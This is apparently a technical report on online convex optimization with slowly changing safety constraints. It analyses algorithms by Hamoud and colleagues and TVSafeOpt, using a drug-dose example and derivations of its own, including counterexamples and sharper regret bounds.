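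The same difficulty arises in bandits with knapsacks, where each action earns a reward and uses up some of a limited stock. Suppose a clinic has 500 units of a drug for 1,000 days and can use one unit per day. During the first 500 days each unit has a benefit of 1. After that, the benefit either rises to 2 or falls to 0 and then stays there. Let a be the share of the stock that the clinic uses in the first half (the example was worked out for this report):

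- If the benefit rises, the best plan saves everything and earns 1,000. The clinic earns 1,000 − 500a, so its regret is 500a.
- If the benefit falls, the best plan uses everything early and earns 500. The clinic earns 500a, so its regret is 500(1 − a).

The two regrets sum to 500, so at least one of them is 250 or more. In general, for a run of T days with a stock of T/2, at least one regret is T/4 or more, even though the benefit changes only once, by 1. Without the shared stock, the result of Besbes and colleagues would give sublinear dynamic regret for a fixed variation budget. The stock prevents this because a unit used early is not available later.

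The regret is still linear if the benefit is constant and the consumption changes instead. If each treatment uses one unit in the first half and either 0.5 or 1.5 units in the second, the clinic's regret is at least T/16 in one of the two cases.

Even a drift cap that shrinks for longer runs does not solve the problem. If the benefit moves from 1 to its new value over the middle 100 days, it changes by only 0.01 per day, but the clinic's regret still exceeds 200 in one of the two cases. By contrast, for a constraint that applies separately in each round, a cap of order 1/T would keep the minimum loss from staying safe constant.

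A more useful measure here is the sum, over all days, of how far each day's benefits and costs are from their average over the whole run. In the first example, the distance is 0.5 every day, so the sum is T/2, which correctly indicates a hard problem. When the sum is small, a plan based on the average is nearly right at every stage, and the clinic doesn't need to guess what will happen later.

### Regular changes in separate constraints

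When the constraint applies to each round separately, regularity does reduce the total violation. In *Structure-Dependent Regret and Constraint Violation Bounds for Online Convex Optimization*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) study slow drift, repeating cycles and occasional switches. The learner sees the whole constraint after each round, and the violation is again the sum of positive parts. They assume that some fixed action has slack in every round.

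For a drift cap δ, they claim a violation of order √(Tδ) in the introduction but give √(Tδ) + Tδ when comparing their method with others. The extra term is larger whenever Tδ exceeds 1. With a million rounds and a cap of 0.0001, √(Tδ) is 10 and Tδ is 100. If the cap is fixed, the full bound grows in proportion to T.

A simpler learner does at least as well in theory (derived here). It takes a gradient step and then moves to the nearest action that satisfied the last constraint. The constraint can rise by at most δ between rounds, so the total violation is at most δT plus the first round's violation. The static benchmark satisfies every round's constraint, so the usual proof gives regret of order √T, whereas Liu and colleagues list √T + Tδ.

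For K abrupt switches in T rounds, Liu and colleagues give a violation of order √(KT), or about 3,200 for ten switches in a million rounds. In that example, the simpler learner breaks the constraint in at most 11 rounds, the first and the one after each switch. Liu and colleagues' method may need less computation because it doesn't have to find the nearest feasible point. In their experiments on real data, it reduced total violation by up to 53 per cent compared with methods that ignore such patterns.

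### "Zero violation" in changing Markov decision processes

In a constrained Markov decision process whose costs change between episodes, "zero violation" may mean that no episode breaks the constraint, or only that the constraint values sum to at most zero, so slack in some episodes can offset breaches in others. The second is much easier to achieve. Suppose an algorithm keeps the sum below √T over T episodes. It can aim for a constraint that is stricter by 1/√T in each episode. If the same bound holds for the stricter constraint, the sum for the original one is at most √T − T/√T = 0.

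With 10,000 episodes, the stricter constraint leaves a margin of 0.01. The first 250 episodes could each exceed the true limit by 0.39 and the other 9,750 each stay 0.01 below it. The total excess and total slack would both be 97.5, so the total violation would be zero even though 250 episodes were unsafe (calculated here).

The regret guarantee can show which meaning of zero violation applies. The dose problem is a special case of these processes, with one state, one step per episode and a policy that gives a treatment with some probability. In that problem, a learner that must be safe in every round and knows only a budget V_g for the total change can have a regret of at least V_g × T. So if a theorem guarantees both sublinear regret and zero violation for every sequence within a fixed variation budget, and the learner sees the costs only after acting, the zero must refer to the total violation.

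## Slowly changing constraints revealed in full after each round

When the learner knows that a dose limit changes by at most δ per round and sees each limit one round late, it can stay safe by giving a dose equal to the last limit minus δ. Hamoud and colleagues extend this rule to actions in any number of dimensions, general convex constraints, and losses that also change each round. Their two algorithms both aim to satisfy the constraint with certainty in every round and keep dynamic regret sublinear. Algorithm 1 solves a full constrained optimisation problem in each round, while Algorithm 2 adjusts a single number instead.

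### The seven assumptions

The guarantees rest on seven assumptions.

| Assumption | What fails without it |
|---|---|
| 1. The action set is convex, easy to project onto, and has diameter R | One bad action could cost an unlimited amount |
| 2. Each loss has slope at most L_f and curvature between μ > 0 and M_f | Two actions with nearly equal losses may be far apart, so a small change can move the best action a long way |
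| 3. Each constraint is convex, with slope at most L_g and curvature at most M_g | Mixing two safe actions may give an unsafe one, and Algorithm 2 has no basis for its step sizes |
| 4. The constraint changes by at most δ per round at any action | No margin is large enough |
| 5. The total change in the losses, V_f, grows more slowly than T | Regret can be linear, though safety is unaffected |
| 6. In every round, some action has slack of at least G | There may be no action that satisfies the constraint with a margin of δ |
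| 7. The learner knows an action that is safe in round 1 | The first action may be unsafe |

A loss with curvature of at least μ is called strongly convex. The loss (1 − x)² has curvature 2 everywhere, while the loss 1 − x from the earlier examples has none.

The cap, the first safe action and a solution to each round's tightened problem are enough to make Algorithm 1 safe. The other assumptions limit regret or make the calculations manageable.

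Safety can also be impossible to guarantee if the cap δ is larger than the gap G. For the drug that works only within 0.1 of a moving target, G = 0.1. If the last target was 0.5 and δ = 0.02, every dose from 0.42 to 0.58 is certain to work in the next round. With δ = 0.15, the next target may be 0.35 or 0.65, and no dose is within 0.1 of both, so no algorithm could guarantee safety. Hamoud and colleagues don't list δ ≤ G as an assumption, but their tightened problem may have no solution without it (worked out here). They let δ shrink as the run gets longer, so the condition holds for long enough runs.

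### Algorithm 1 solves the last round's problem with a margin

In round 1, the learner plays the known safe action. From then on, it chooses x_t as the action that

minimises f_{t−1}(x) subject to g_{t−1}(x) + δ ≤ 0.

It behaves as if the last loss and constraint were still in force, except that it demands slack of δ. The proof of safety takes one line:

g_t(x_t) ≤ g_{t−1}(x_t) + δ ≤ 0.

The first inequality is the drift cap, and the second is the condition the learner imposed when choosing x_t. The argument doesn't involve the losses, so an adversary that changes them abruptly can increase regret but can't make an action unsafe.

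For strongly convex losses, Hamoud and colleagues prove that the dynamic regret is at most

L_f R + L_f √(2λ̂/μ) · √(V_g T) + L_f √(2/μ) · √(V_f T),

where λ̂ = L_f R/G. This is of order √((V_f + V_g)T). Since V_g here stands for δT and not for the constraint's actual movement, the middle term is a constant times T√δ.

The square roots come from how the proof compares x_t with the best safe action x_t*. Both actions are optimal for nearly the same problem, and the proof first shows that μ times the squared distance between them is at most of order δ plus the change in the loss. The distance is therefore at most of order √δ when the losses are stable. The proof then multiplies this distance by the steepest slope L_f to bound the difference in loss, which gives a bound of order √δ, much larger than δ when δ is small.

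### A sharper regret bound for Algorithm 1

Comparing losses directly avoids this (the derivation was done for this report). Assume 2δ ≤ G, and let z_t be an action with slack G in round t.

1. Mix the best safe action with z_t: y = (1 − θ)x_t* + θz_t, where θ = 2δ/G.
2. Because g_t is convex, g_t(y) ≤ −θG = −2δ. By the drift cap, g_{t−1}(y) ≤ −δ. So y was among the actions that Algorithm 1 could choose for round t.
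3. The algorithm chose the one with the lowest last loss, so f_{t−1}(x_t) ≤ f_{t−1}(y). Since y is at most θR away from x_t*, this is at most f_{t−1}(x_t*) + θL_f R.
4. Replacing f_{t−1} by f_t on both sides adds at most twice the largest change in the loss between the two rounds.

Summing over all rounds, with at most L_f R for the first, gives

regret ≤ L_f R + 2V_f + 2(L_f R/G)δT.

This doesn't require the losses to be strongly convex, or even convex, as long as the learner can still solve the tightened problem.

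Suppose the loss is (1 − x)², the limit never falls below 0.4, and δ = 0.0001. Then L_f = 2, μ = 2, R = 1 and G = 0.4. Over 10,000 rounds with a constant loss function, the bound of Hamoud and colleagues is about 449 and the sharper bound is 12. If the limit stays at 0.6, the algorithm's regret after the first round is about 0.8 (calculated here).

The sharper bound also allows a larger cap δ. For regret of order √T with stable losses, the published bound requires δ to shrink like 1/T, but the sharper bound requires only 1/√T. Learners that are certainly safe cannot avoid this condition, because their regret is at least of order δT in the worst case. In the earlier example of a shallow straight-line constraint, L_f and R are both 1, so the sharper bound is 2δT/G plus a constant. The lower bound there is δT/G, so Algorithm 1 is within a factor of about two of the best possible. Hamoud and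 colleagues left the question of lower bounds open.

The term 2V_f can't be improved by more than a constant factor either. Suppose actions range from −1 to 1, all of them are safe, and a fair coin flip in each round sets the loss to σx or −σx. The learner's expected loss is 0 per round whatever it does, while the best action for each round has a loss of −σ. The expected regret is therefore σT, and the expected total change in the losses is σ(T − 1) (worked out here).

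Without an unknown constraint, the corresponding strategy is to play the minimiser of the last loss. *Tracking Slowly Moving Clairvoyant* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) analyses this strategy and notes, crediting earlier work, that full information allows dynamic regret of order V_f, or a constant if V_f is below 1. By contrast, Besbes and colleagues derived the rate √(V_f T) for strongly convex losses with noisy feedback. Hamoud and colleagues remark that their own rate resembles this one, although their learner sees every function exactly and so has no noise to average out.

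### The cost follows the assumed cap

The margin is δ in every round, whether or not the constraint moves. The mixing argument can separate the two effects. Let v_t be the actual change in the constraint before round t, and use θ = (δ + v_t)/G instead of 2δ/G. The result is

regret ≤ L_f R + 2V_f + (L_f R/G)(δT + total actual change).

Even if the constraint never moves, the last term is still (L_f R/G)δT, so the bound on the extra loss from staying safe is at least half of what it is when the constraint moves by the full δ in every round.

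With the loss 1 − x, the regret is δT plus the net rise of the limit, as derived earlier. With an assumed cap of δ = 0.001 and T = 10,000 rounds, the regret is 10 if the limit never moves and 10.1 if it rises by 0.1 in total, so almost all of the regret comes from the unused margin.

Knowing in advance when changes can happen reduces this extra loss. The safety proof doesn't require the cap to be the same in every round, so a known cap δ_t can replace δ, and the part of the extra loss that comes from the assumed cap becomes (L_f R/G) times the sum of the caps. Suppose a patient's tolerance can change by up to 0.05, but only after one of ten scheduled treatments in a run of 1,000 rounds. If the loss is 1 − x and the limit never actually changes, using the margin only in the ten rounds after those treatments adds 0.5 to the total loss, while using it in every round adds 50 (worked out here).

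### Algorithm 2 replaces the constraint with a price

The tightened problem is trivial in one dimension, but solving it in every round may be slow with thousands of variables and a complicated constraint. Algorithm 2 replaces the constraint with a penalty λg(x), where the Lagrange multiplier λ ≥ 0 sets the weight on the constraint value. The learner then minimises f(x) + λg(x) over the simple action set. It ignores the constraint when λ is zero and chooses actions with more slack when λ is larger.

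The learner solves the constrained problem once, after round 1, to obtain a starting price. After each later round t − 1, it does the following:

1. It finds the trial action that minimises f_{t−1}(x) + λ_{t−1}g_{t−1}(x).
2. It calculates s, the value of g_{t−1} at the trial action plus δ.
3. It sets λ_t = λ_{t−1} + γs, or zero if this is negative, where γ is a step size.
4. It plays the action x_t that minimises f_{t−1}(x) + λ_t g_{t−1}(x).

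The learner never plays the trial action. It only uses it to check whether the old price is still high enough.

In the theory of constrained optimisation, s is the slope at λ_{t−1} of the dual function

d(λ) = the minimum over x of f_{t−1}(x) + λ(g_{t−1}(x) + δ).

This function is concave and peaks at a value λ* for which the minimising action is the one Algorithm 1 would play. Algorithm 2 takes a single step towards the peak instead of finding it.

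The safety lemma identifies which prices are high enough. Write s(λ) for the slope of d at any price λ. Then

g_t(x_t) ≤ g_{t−1}(x_t) + δ = s(λ_t),

where the inequality is the drift cap and the equality holds because x_t is the minimising action at the price λ_t. The action is therefore safe if s(λ_t) ≤ 0. Since d is concave, s(λ) never increases with λ, so every price from λ* upwards is safe. A price above λ* costs performance, and a price below it may cost safety.

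### Why the safe and danger phases need different steps

If s ≤ 0 at the old price, that price is high enough, and the learner may lower it, but not below λ*. Hamoud and colleagues call this a safe phase. If s > 0, the learner is in a danger phase and must raise the price to at least λ*. The learner takes only one step, so the step must not be too long in a safe phase or too short in a danger phase.

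How far away λ* is depends on the curvature of the dual function, the rate at which s(λ) falls as λ rises. With one action variable and the minimiser inside the action set, this curvature is

(slope of g)² / (curvature of f + λg).

It is at most L_g²/μ. In a safe phase, a step size of at most μ/L_g² therefore can't raise s above zero.

The danger phase needs a lower bound on the curvature, which comes from the Slater gap. A convex function that is near zero at one action and at most −G at another, no more than R away, can't be flat near zero. At any action where g is at least −G/2, its slope is at least G/(2R). This gives the lower bound

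μ_d = G² / (4R²(M_f + λ̂M_g)).

Hamoud and colleagues conclude that λ* is at most 2s/μ_d above the old value of λ, so a step size of at least 2/μ_d is large enough. Their factor of two is unnecessary. If s(λ) falls at a rate of at least μ_d as λ increases, it reaches zero within a distance of s/μ_d, so a step size of 1/μ_d is enough wherever the curvature bound holds (this report's derivation).

### A limit that falls from 0.6 to 0.55

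In one example, the loss is (1 − x)², the constraint is x ≤ b_t, and δ = 0.05. At a price λ, the learner gives the dose 1 − λ/2, or 0 if that is negative. The last limit was 0.6 and the price is 0.9, so the dose is 0.55. The limit now falls by δ, the most the cap allows, to 0.55, so the dose is safe with no margin.

The limit could fall again, to 0.5, so the next dose must not exceed 0.5. The trial dose at the old price is still 0.55, so s = 0.55 − 0.55 + 0.05 = 0.05, which makes this a danger phase. The true curvature of the dual function is 1/2 while the dose is between 0 and 1, so the step size 2/μ_d is 4. The price rises to 0.9 + 4 × 0.05 = 1.1, and the next dose is 0.45, whereas Algorithm 1 would give 0.5.

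With G = 0.4, R = 1, M_f = 2 and M_g = 0, the general formula gives μ_d = 0.02 and a much larger step size of 100. The price then jumps to 5.9, and the dose drops to 0. In the safe phase that follows, the step size is μ/L_g² = 2, so the price falls by only 1 per round at first. The table assumes the limit stays at 0.55. All figures in this subsection are this report's own calculations.

| Rounds after the fall | Price, true curvature | Dose | Price, general formula | Dose |
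|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 0.45 | 5.9 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 4.9 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 3.9 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 2.9 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 1.9 | 0.05 |
| 6 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 1.0 | 0.50 |

With the general formula, the patient gets almost no treatment for five rounds because the limit fell by 0.05. The regret over those rounds is about 3.9, compared with 0.24 for Algorithm 1. The formula allows for slopes as small as G/(2R) = 0.2, but the constraint here has slope 1. Curvature depends on the square of the slope, so the formula underestimates the curvature by a factor of 25.

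A smaller cap makes these dips shallower. If δ is 0.001 and the limit falls by 0.001, the dose drops by 0.05 for one round and then recovers.

Using the same step size in both phases could be unsafe. Suppose the learner used the danger phase's step size of 4 in the safe phase too. From a price of 1.1, where s = −0.05, the price would fall to 0.9 and the dose would return to 0.55. If the limit then fell to 0.5, the dose would be too high by 0.05. If the learner instead used a step size of 1 in the danger phase, the price would rise only to 0.95, and the dose of 0.525 would exceed a limit of 0.5.

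Hamoud and colleagues stress that no constant step size satisfies both of their conditions. In this example, the extra factor of two is the only reason. Without it, the true curvature gives a step size of 2 in both phases, and Algorithm 2 gives the same doses as Algorithm 1. A learner with only rough bounds on the curvature needs two different step sizes.

### A gap in the safety proof of Algorithm 2

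The lower bound μ_d relies on a curvature formula that is valid only if the minimising action lies in the interior of the action set. If the minimiser is on the boundary, a small change in price may not move it, and the dual function then has no curvature. Hamoud and colleagues do not rule this case out, and the following counterexample, worked out for this report, meets all seven of their assumptions.

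Doses range from 0 to 1, the limit is always 0.95, and δ = 0.01. The loss in round 1 is (0.5 − x)², so the learner starts with a constraint multiplier of zero and gives 0.5 in round 2. From round 2 on, the loss is (2 − x)², which is lowest at 2, so the trial dose after round 2 is the maximum, 1, and s = 1 − 0.95 + 0.01 = 0.06. With G = 0.95, the danger step 2/μ_d is about 17.7, which raises the multiplier to 1.06. But the dose stays at 1 until the multiplier exceeds 2, so the learner gives 1 in round 3 and exceeds the limit by 0.05, although the limit hasn't moved.

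The safety lemma is still correct, but the step is too short to reach a safe price, which must be at least 2.12. Assuming that all the minimisers lie inside the action set is enough to fix this. Algorithm 1 is unaffected because its safety proof uses neither prices nor curvature.

With a single constraint, the learner can also avoid the curvature bound by searching for λ* directly. It has seen both functions in full, so it can calculate s(λ) at any price λ. The price λ* lies between 0 and L_f R/(G − δ), by the same argument as Hamoud and colleagues' bound L_f R/G for the problem without the margin. If s(0) ≤ 0, the learner uses a price of zero. Otherwise it repeatedly halves the interval, keeping the half in which s changes sign, and finally uses the upper end, where s is at most zero. The resulting action is safe by the safety lemma.

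In the example with the falling limit, the interval is initially 5.7 long, and 20 halvings locate λ* to within about 0.000005. This takes about 20 minimisations per round instead of two, but gives almost exactly the same dose as Algorithm 1 and needs no step sizes (worked out here). Algorithm 2 therefore has only a limited advantage over a full solution when there is one constraint. Combining several constraints by taking their maximum doesn't fit its assumptions well, because the maximum of smooth functions can have kinks.

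### Regret of Algorithm 2, and losses without strong convexity

For strongly convex losses, Hamoud and colleagues give a regret bound of order √((V_f + V_g)T) for both algorithms. The proof for Algorithm 2 first bounds the regret of the prices. In a danger phase, each price is close to the latest λ*, because λ* moves only a little per round. In a safe phase, the price can only fall, and the total fall limits how much unnecessary slack can accumulate. The proof then converts the bound on the prices' regret into one on the regret of the actions.

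The safe-phase argument also has a gap, because the constraint's multiplier can't fall below zero. If the best dose is 0.5 and the limit is 0.95, the multiplier stays at zero while the slack adds up indefinitely. The gap probably does little harm to the result, since the learner already gives the best dose in such rounds.

The constants are a bigger practical problem. In the dose example with G = 0.4, the safe-phase part of the bound includes a term of about 21,000 × T√δ. The loss never exceeds 1 per round, so the bound is uninformative unless δ is below about two billionths (calculated here).

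If the losses are convex but not strongly convex, Algorithm 2 can't be used unchanged. With the loss 1 − x, for example, the learner minimises 1 − x + λ(x − b), which gives a dose of 1 when the multiplier λ is below 1 and a dose of 0 when it is above 1. Hamoud and colleagues therefore add a small curved term, (μ/2)‖x‖², to every loss. In the example, the dose becomes (1 − λ)/μ, kept between 0 and 1, so it changes continuously with λ. But with μ = 0.1, changing λ by 0.01 can still change the dose by 0.1.

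A larger μ makes the dose less sensitive to the price, but the added term distorts the loss by up to μR²T/2 over the run. Hamoud and colleagues choose μ to balance the two effects. They apply the same method to Algorithm 1, for which a small μ does less harm. The table omits constants, and its last column, calculated for this report, is for a million rounds with V_f + V_g = 1.

| Algorithm | Losses | Order of the regret bound | Value |
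|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm 1 | Strongly convex | √((V_f + V_g)T) | 1,000 |
| Algorithm 2 | Strongly convex | √((V_f + V_g)T) | 1,000 |
| Algorithm 1 | Convex | (V_f + V_g)^{1/3} T^{2/3} | 10,000 |
| Algorithm 2 | Convex | (V_f + V_g)^{1/7} T^{6/7} | 139,000 |
| Algorithm 1, sharper bound | Convex | V_f + V_g, plus a constant | 1 |

V_g is again δT in every row. The sharper bound applies to Algorithm 1 even without the curved term. Algorithm 1's published rate for convex losses again matches one that Besbes and colleagues obtained with noisy feedback. Yang and colleagues list that rate as V_f^{1/3} T^{2/3}.

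### Whether the result was the first of its kind

Hamoud and colleagues describe their results as the first theoretical guarantees of zero violation in every round for online convex optimization with changing constraints. Taken literally, this claim is too broad, because Zhou and Tzoumas had already proved in 2023 safety and a dynamic regret bound for changing constraint sets, although their learner sees each set before acting.

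*Safe Online Convex Optimization with First-order Feedback*, by Hutchinson and Alizadeh, is a closer competitor. Its algorithm satisfies an unknown constraint in every round and extends to constraints that vary over time. It appeared at the American Control Conference in 2024, a year before the paper by Hamoud and colleagues. The learner receives less information, only the value and gradient of the constraint at the action it played. Hamoud and colleagues call the work concurrent and point out that it requires strongly convex constraints and feasible sets that only grow, so that a safe action remains safe.

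The claim to be first is plausible in a narrower form. Hamoud and colleagues appear to be the first to guarantee both safety in every round and sublinear dynamic regret when the constraint is revealed only after the action and can tighten as well as loosen. TVSafeOpt also handles drifting constraints, but its learner observes them only through noisy measurements.

Other work comes close to guaranteeing safety in every round under changing constraints. *Simultaneously Achieving Sublinear Regret and Constraint Violations for Online Convex Optimization* (2021) combines sublinear dynamic regret with a total violation bounded by a constant when consecutive constraints are similar enough, without needing a Slater gap. But a constant total can still include a serious violation in one round. *Constrained Online Convex Optimization with Polyak Feasibility Steps* (Hutchinson and Alizadeh, 2025) achieves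 safety in every round with static regret of order √T, again using values and gradients at the actions played, but only for a fixed constraint.

Hamoud and colleagues report no experiments, so it is unclear how the step sizes would perform in practice. The dose example does suggest that the general formula can be very conservative.

Little later work appears to cite the paper. Liu and colleagues do, and they use the same drift cap, but their comparison table lists its regret bound as "N/A" even though the paper proves dynamic regret bounds for both of its algorithms. Their own method also adjusts a multiplier, but it allows breaches. The multiplier normally rises only after an action has exceeded the constraint, and the method resets it to zero when it detects an abrupt change. In the dose example with the loss (1 − x)², only the multiplier keeps the dose below 1, so if it is reset just after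 the limit drops, the next step raises the dose. The multiplier then has to build up again through further breaches. That may be acceptable when only the total violation matters, but a learner that has to be safe in every round must raise its multiplier before the constraint tightens.

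## Slowly changing constraints known only through noisy measurements

A margin of δ is enough to keep the learner safe when it sees each constraint in full, one round late. Suppose it instead gets a single noisy reading per round, at the dose it gave. Pooling all past readings, as OSOCO does, gives an outdated estimate once the limit moves, but using only the latest reading does nothing to reduce the noise.

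### How many readings to average

The trade-off can be worked out in the dose example (the derivations and figures in this subsection are this report's own). Each dose minus its reading measures the limit, with noise of standard deviation σ. Averaging the last W measurements reduces the noise to σ/√W. The limit may have moved by up to δW since the oldest of them, so the total error is about

σ/√W + δW.

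This is smallest at W = (σ/2δ)^{2/3}, where the noise term is twice the drift term. The figures below use σ = 0.1 and δ = 0.001.

| Readings averaged | Noise | Drift | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.001 | 0.101 |
| 5 | 0.045 | 0.005 | 0.050 |
| 14 | 0.027 | 0.014 | 0.041 |
| 50 | 0.014 | 0.050 | 0.064 |
| 200 | 0.007 | 0.200 | 0.207 |

The best window is about 14 readings, which gives an error of about 0.04, or forty times the drift per round. The formula slightly overstates the error because the average reading is half as old as the oldest. Correcting for this gives a best window of about 22 readings and an error of 0.033.

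A margin of 0.04 is still too small for safety in every round because it covers only one standard error of noise. If the limit falls by 0.001 per round, about one dose in ten is too high. If the margin instead covers five standard errors, as in the earlier example with pooled data, the best window is 40 readings and the margin is 0.12. Over 10,000 rounds with a constant limit and the loss 1 − x, that margin adds about 1,190 to the total loss, compared with 10 for a learner that observes each limit exactly.

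With the best window, the error is proportional to σ^{2/3}δ^{1/3}, so making the drift 1,000 times slower reduces the error only by a factor of ten. For regret of order √T, the cap δ has to shrink like 1/T^{3/2}, whereas 1/√T is enough with exact feedback.

A better estimator can't avoid this if the noise is normally distributed. A limit that has stayed at 0.6 is hard to tell from one that has fallen by 0.001 in each of the last 30 rounds, including the current one, and is now 0.57. Even the best test on the past readings separates the two by less than one standard deviation. If the learner gives more than 0.57 with probability at most 1 per cent when the limit has fallen, it can do so with probability at most about 8 per cent when the limit has stayed at 0.6. It therefore usually stays at least 0.03 below a limit that hasn't moved.

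### A Gaussian process over actions and time

*Safe Time-Varying Optimization based on Gaussian Processes with Spatio-Temporal Kernel* (Li, Zagorowska and colleagues, 2024) gives an algorithm for this setting called TVSafeOpt, which allows several constraints and does not need them to be convex. It extends SafeOpt (Yanan Sui and colleagues, 2015), a method for fixed constraints that starts from a few known safe actions and adds others once the data show that they are safe. SafeOpt requires a safe set that never shrinks, as *Safety and optimality in learning-based control at low computational cost* (2025) points out, but the set has to be able to shrink if the constraint drifts.

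Both methods model the unknown functions with a Gaussian process, which treats the function's values at any finite set of inputs as jointly normal random variables. A kernel κ specifies how strongly the values at two inputs are correlated, so a reading at one input also gives information about similar inputs. In TVSafeOpt an input is a pair z = (x, t) of an action and a time. After readings y with noise σ, the model's estimate at z and the variance of that estimate are

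- mean: μ(z) = kᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹y;
- variance: s²(z) = κ(z, z) − kᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹k.

The matrix K holds the kernel values between all pairs of past inputs, and the vector k holds those between z and each past input.

In their experiments, Li and colleagues multiply a kernel for actions by a kernel for time, exp(−(t − t′)²/2τ²). For the constraint in their synthetic example, τ is 15 rounds, so two values at the same action have a correlation of 0.61 if they are 15 rounds apart, 0.14 at 30 and 0.01 at 45. Old readings lose their influence gradually, so the method requires a choice of τ instead of a window.

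### How TVSafeOpt updates its safe set

TVSafeOpt also needs two kinds of Lipschitz constant. L_x limits how steeply the functions can change between actions, and L(t) limits how much they can change at any action between rounds t and t + 1. L(t) is therefore a drift cap that may vary from round to round. In each round the learner does the following (Li and colleagues define safety as a constraint value of at least zero, so the signs here are reversed):

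1. It computes a new confidence interval, μ ± βs, for the constraint value at each action.
2. It widens the previous round's interval by L(t − 1) at both ends and keeps the part that overlaps with the new one.
3. It declares an action x′ safe if the previous safe set contains an action x for which the upper end of the interval, plus L_x times the distance from x to x′, plus L(t), is at most zero. With several constraints, x′ has to pass this test for each of them.
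4. From the safe set it selects the actions that might be the best and those where a favourable reading could add new safe actions. It plays the one with the widest interval.

Suppose the interval for the constraint value at a dose of 0.4 was −0.25 to −0.10 in the last round, and L is 0.01. Widening the interval by L at each end gives −0.26 to −0.09. If the new estimate is −0.22 to −0.05, the overlap is −0.22 to −0.09. With L_x = 1, doses up to 0.48 are safe. If the next ten rounds added no useful information about the dose of 0.4, the upper end would rise to +0.01 and that dose would leave the safe set.

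The safety theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − p, every action in every round's safe set satisfies all constraints. It requires the multiplier

β_t = B + σ√(2(γ_t + 1 + ln(1/p))).

B is a known bound on the norm of the unknown functions. The norm is large when a function has large values or varies faster than expected from the kernel. The information capacity γ_t is the most information about the functions that could be gained from t readings.

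The proof first assumes that the previous interval contained the true value. The widened interval then contains the new value, because the value moved by at most L(t − 1). The new confidence interval also contains the new value with high probability, so the overlap of the two intervals does too. The true constraint value at x′ is then at most the upper end of the overlap at x plus L_x times the distance between x and x′, and the test in step 3 keeps this bound at or below −L(t).

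This shows that the extra L(t) in step 3 isn't needed for safety in the current round. It ensures that every action in the set would also be safe in the next round, but it requires additional slack. The proof also uses slack of at least L(0) at every initial action, although the assumption Li and colleagues state requires only some slack.

### The norm bound does most of the work

The norm bound implies a drift cap (derived here). For a kernel like the one above, the function's value at any action can change by at most about B/τ per round, or 0.067 when B = 1 and τ = 15. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) uses the same kind of inequality to bound how much a fixed function changes between actions, which replaces the separate Lipschitz constant. Li and colleagues note that Lipschitz constants are hard to estimate in practice, and their appendix gives a version of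 the safe-set update that doesn't need them and accepts every action whose interval lies entirely on the safe side.

B is harder to replace, and a valid B can be very large. If κ(z, z) is at most 1, as the theorem assumes, B must be at least the largest absolute value of any of the functions, including the reward. In the synthetic example, the reward is about −56 at one corner of the search space, so B is at least 56. A multiplier that large makes the interval after the first reading so wide that the safe set is empty at the first update and the algorithm stops (worked out here). The experiment must therefore have used a smaller multiplier than the theorem requires.

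*A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues, 2026) reports that most practical applications of safe Bayesian optimisation, the family of methods to which SafeOpt belongs, set the multiplier to a constant such as 2 or 3. It adds that this often invalidates the guarantee, though the resulting behaviour may still be cautious. *Towards safe control parameter tuning in distributed multi-agent systems* (Tokmak, Schön and Baumann, 2025) presents a later method for changing conditions that also assumes a known norm bound. Several agents tune their controllers at once, each seeing only its neighbours' settings. To each agent, the changes that distant agents make look like drift over time, so the method models them with a kernel over settings and time. The paper tests the method only in simulation.

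Long runs cause a further problem, because with a kernel that forgets at a fixed rate, new rounds keep counting as new information. The capacity γ_t grows in proportion to t, and a valid B grows like √T even for a limit that never moves. Suppose the learner applies the time kernel with τ = 15 to a dose limit that stays at 0.6, with noise of 0.1 and p = 0.01. At the end of a run of 100 rounds, the interval extends at least 0.14 in each direction. This rises to 0.42 for a run of 1,000 rounds and 1.3 for 10,000 (calculated here). In the longest run, the learner cannot certify even a dose of 0. A larger τ slows this growth but doesn't stop it.

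A Lipschitz constant is easier to interpret than a norm. *Lipschitz Safe Bayesian Optimization for Automotive Control* (2025) uses Lipschitz bounds instead of a norm bound for fixed constraints and aims for a guarantee that holds with certainty. According to Stenger and colleagues, the Lipschitz-only approach also assumes that the noise is bounded.

The same idea extends to drifting limits (worked out here). If the noise never exceeds θ and the dose limit was measured as m s rounds ago, the current limit is at least m − θ − δs. The learner can use the highest of these values as its dose. For noise spread evenly between −0.1 and 0.1 and δ = 0.001, this dose is certain to be safe and is on average about 0.02 below the limit. The margin is much smaller than the 0.12 above because a few readings have errors close to +θ, and subtracting θ from those readings gives almost exactly the limit at the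 time. However, if the true noise can exceed the assumed bound, a single bad reading can make the dose unsafe.

Time constants have their own drawback because L(t) must cover every action in the search space, even those far from the safe region. In the synthetic example, the constraint changes by at most about 0.13 per round inside the safe region but by up to 0.38 elsewhere. Slack is never more than 1, so in the rounds when the constraint changes fastest, step 3 excludes over a third of the safe region even if the learner knows the constraint exactly (calculated here).

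### Optimality only after the problem stops changing

Li and colleagues prove no regret bound for functions that keep changing. Their optimality theorem applies if the reward and the constraints stop changing for a period. Within some number of rounds k, the learner can then name an action whose reward is within ε of the best in a certain region. The learner names the action with the best pessimistic reward estimate but plays the one with the widest interval.

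The region contains the actions the learner could reach from its initial set if it always kept a margin of ε plus the sum of all the drift caps L(t). If L(t) = 0.001 in each of 1,000 rounds, the caps sum to 1, which is more than any slack in the dose example.

The number of rounds must satisfy

k/(β_k²γ_k) ≥ b(n + 1)/ε²,

where n is the number of actions that could be reached without any margin, and b depends only on the noise. With a kernel that forgets at a fixed rate, γ_k is at least proportional to k, so the left side never exceeds a constant. If ε is small, no k satisfies the condition, however long the problem stays the same (worked out here). The kernel continues to discount old readings even when they are still accurate, so the uncertainty levels off instead of falling to zero.

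### The synthetic and gas-compressor experiments

In the synthetic experiment, the safe region is a disc of radius 1 that moves back and forth over a distance of 1, with a period of 50 rounds. Both TVSafeOpt and SafeOpt start from one safe point on a grid of 10,000 and receive measurements with noise of 0.01. The starting point is unsafe in rounds 30 and 170, when the disc has moved away, but SafeOpt still counts it as safe. In the three rounds that Li and colleagues show, only TVSafeOpt's safe sets lie within the true safe region. Adapting to the change also improved performance in this example, with TVSafeOpt having 77.3 per cent less cumulative regret than SafeOpt.

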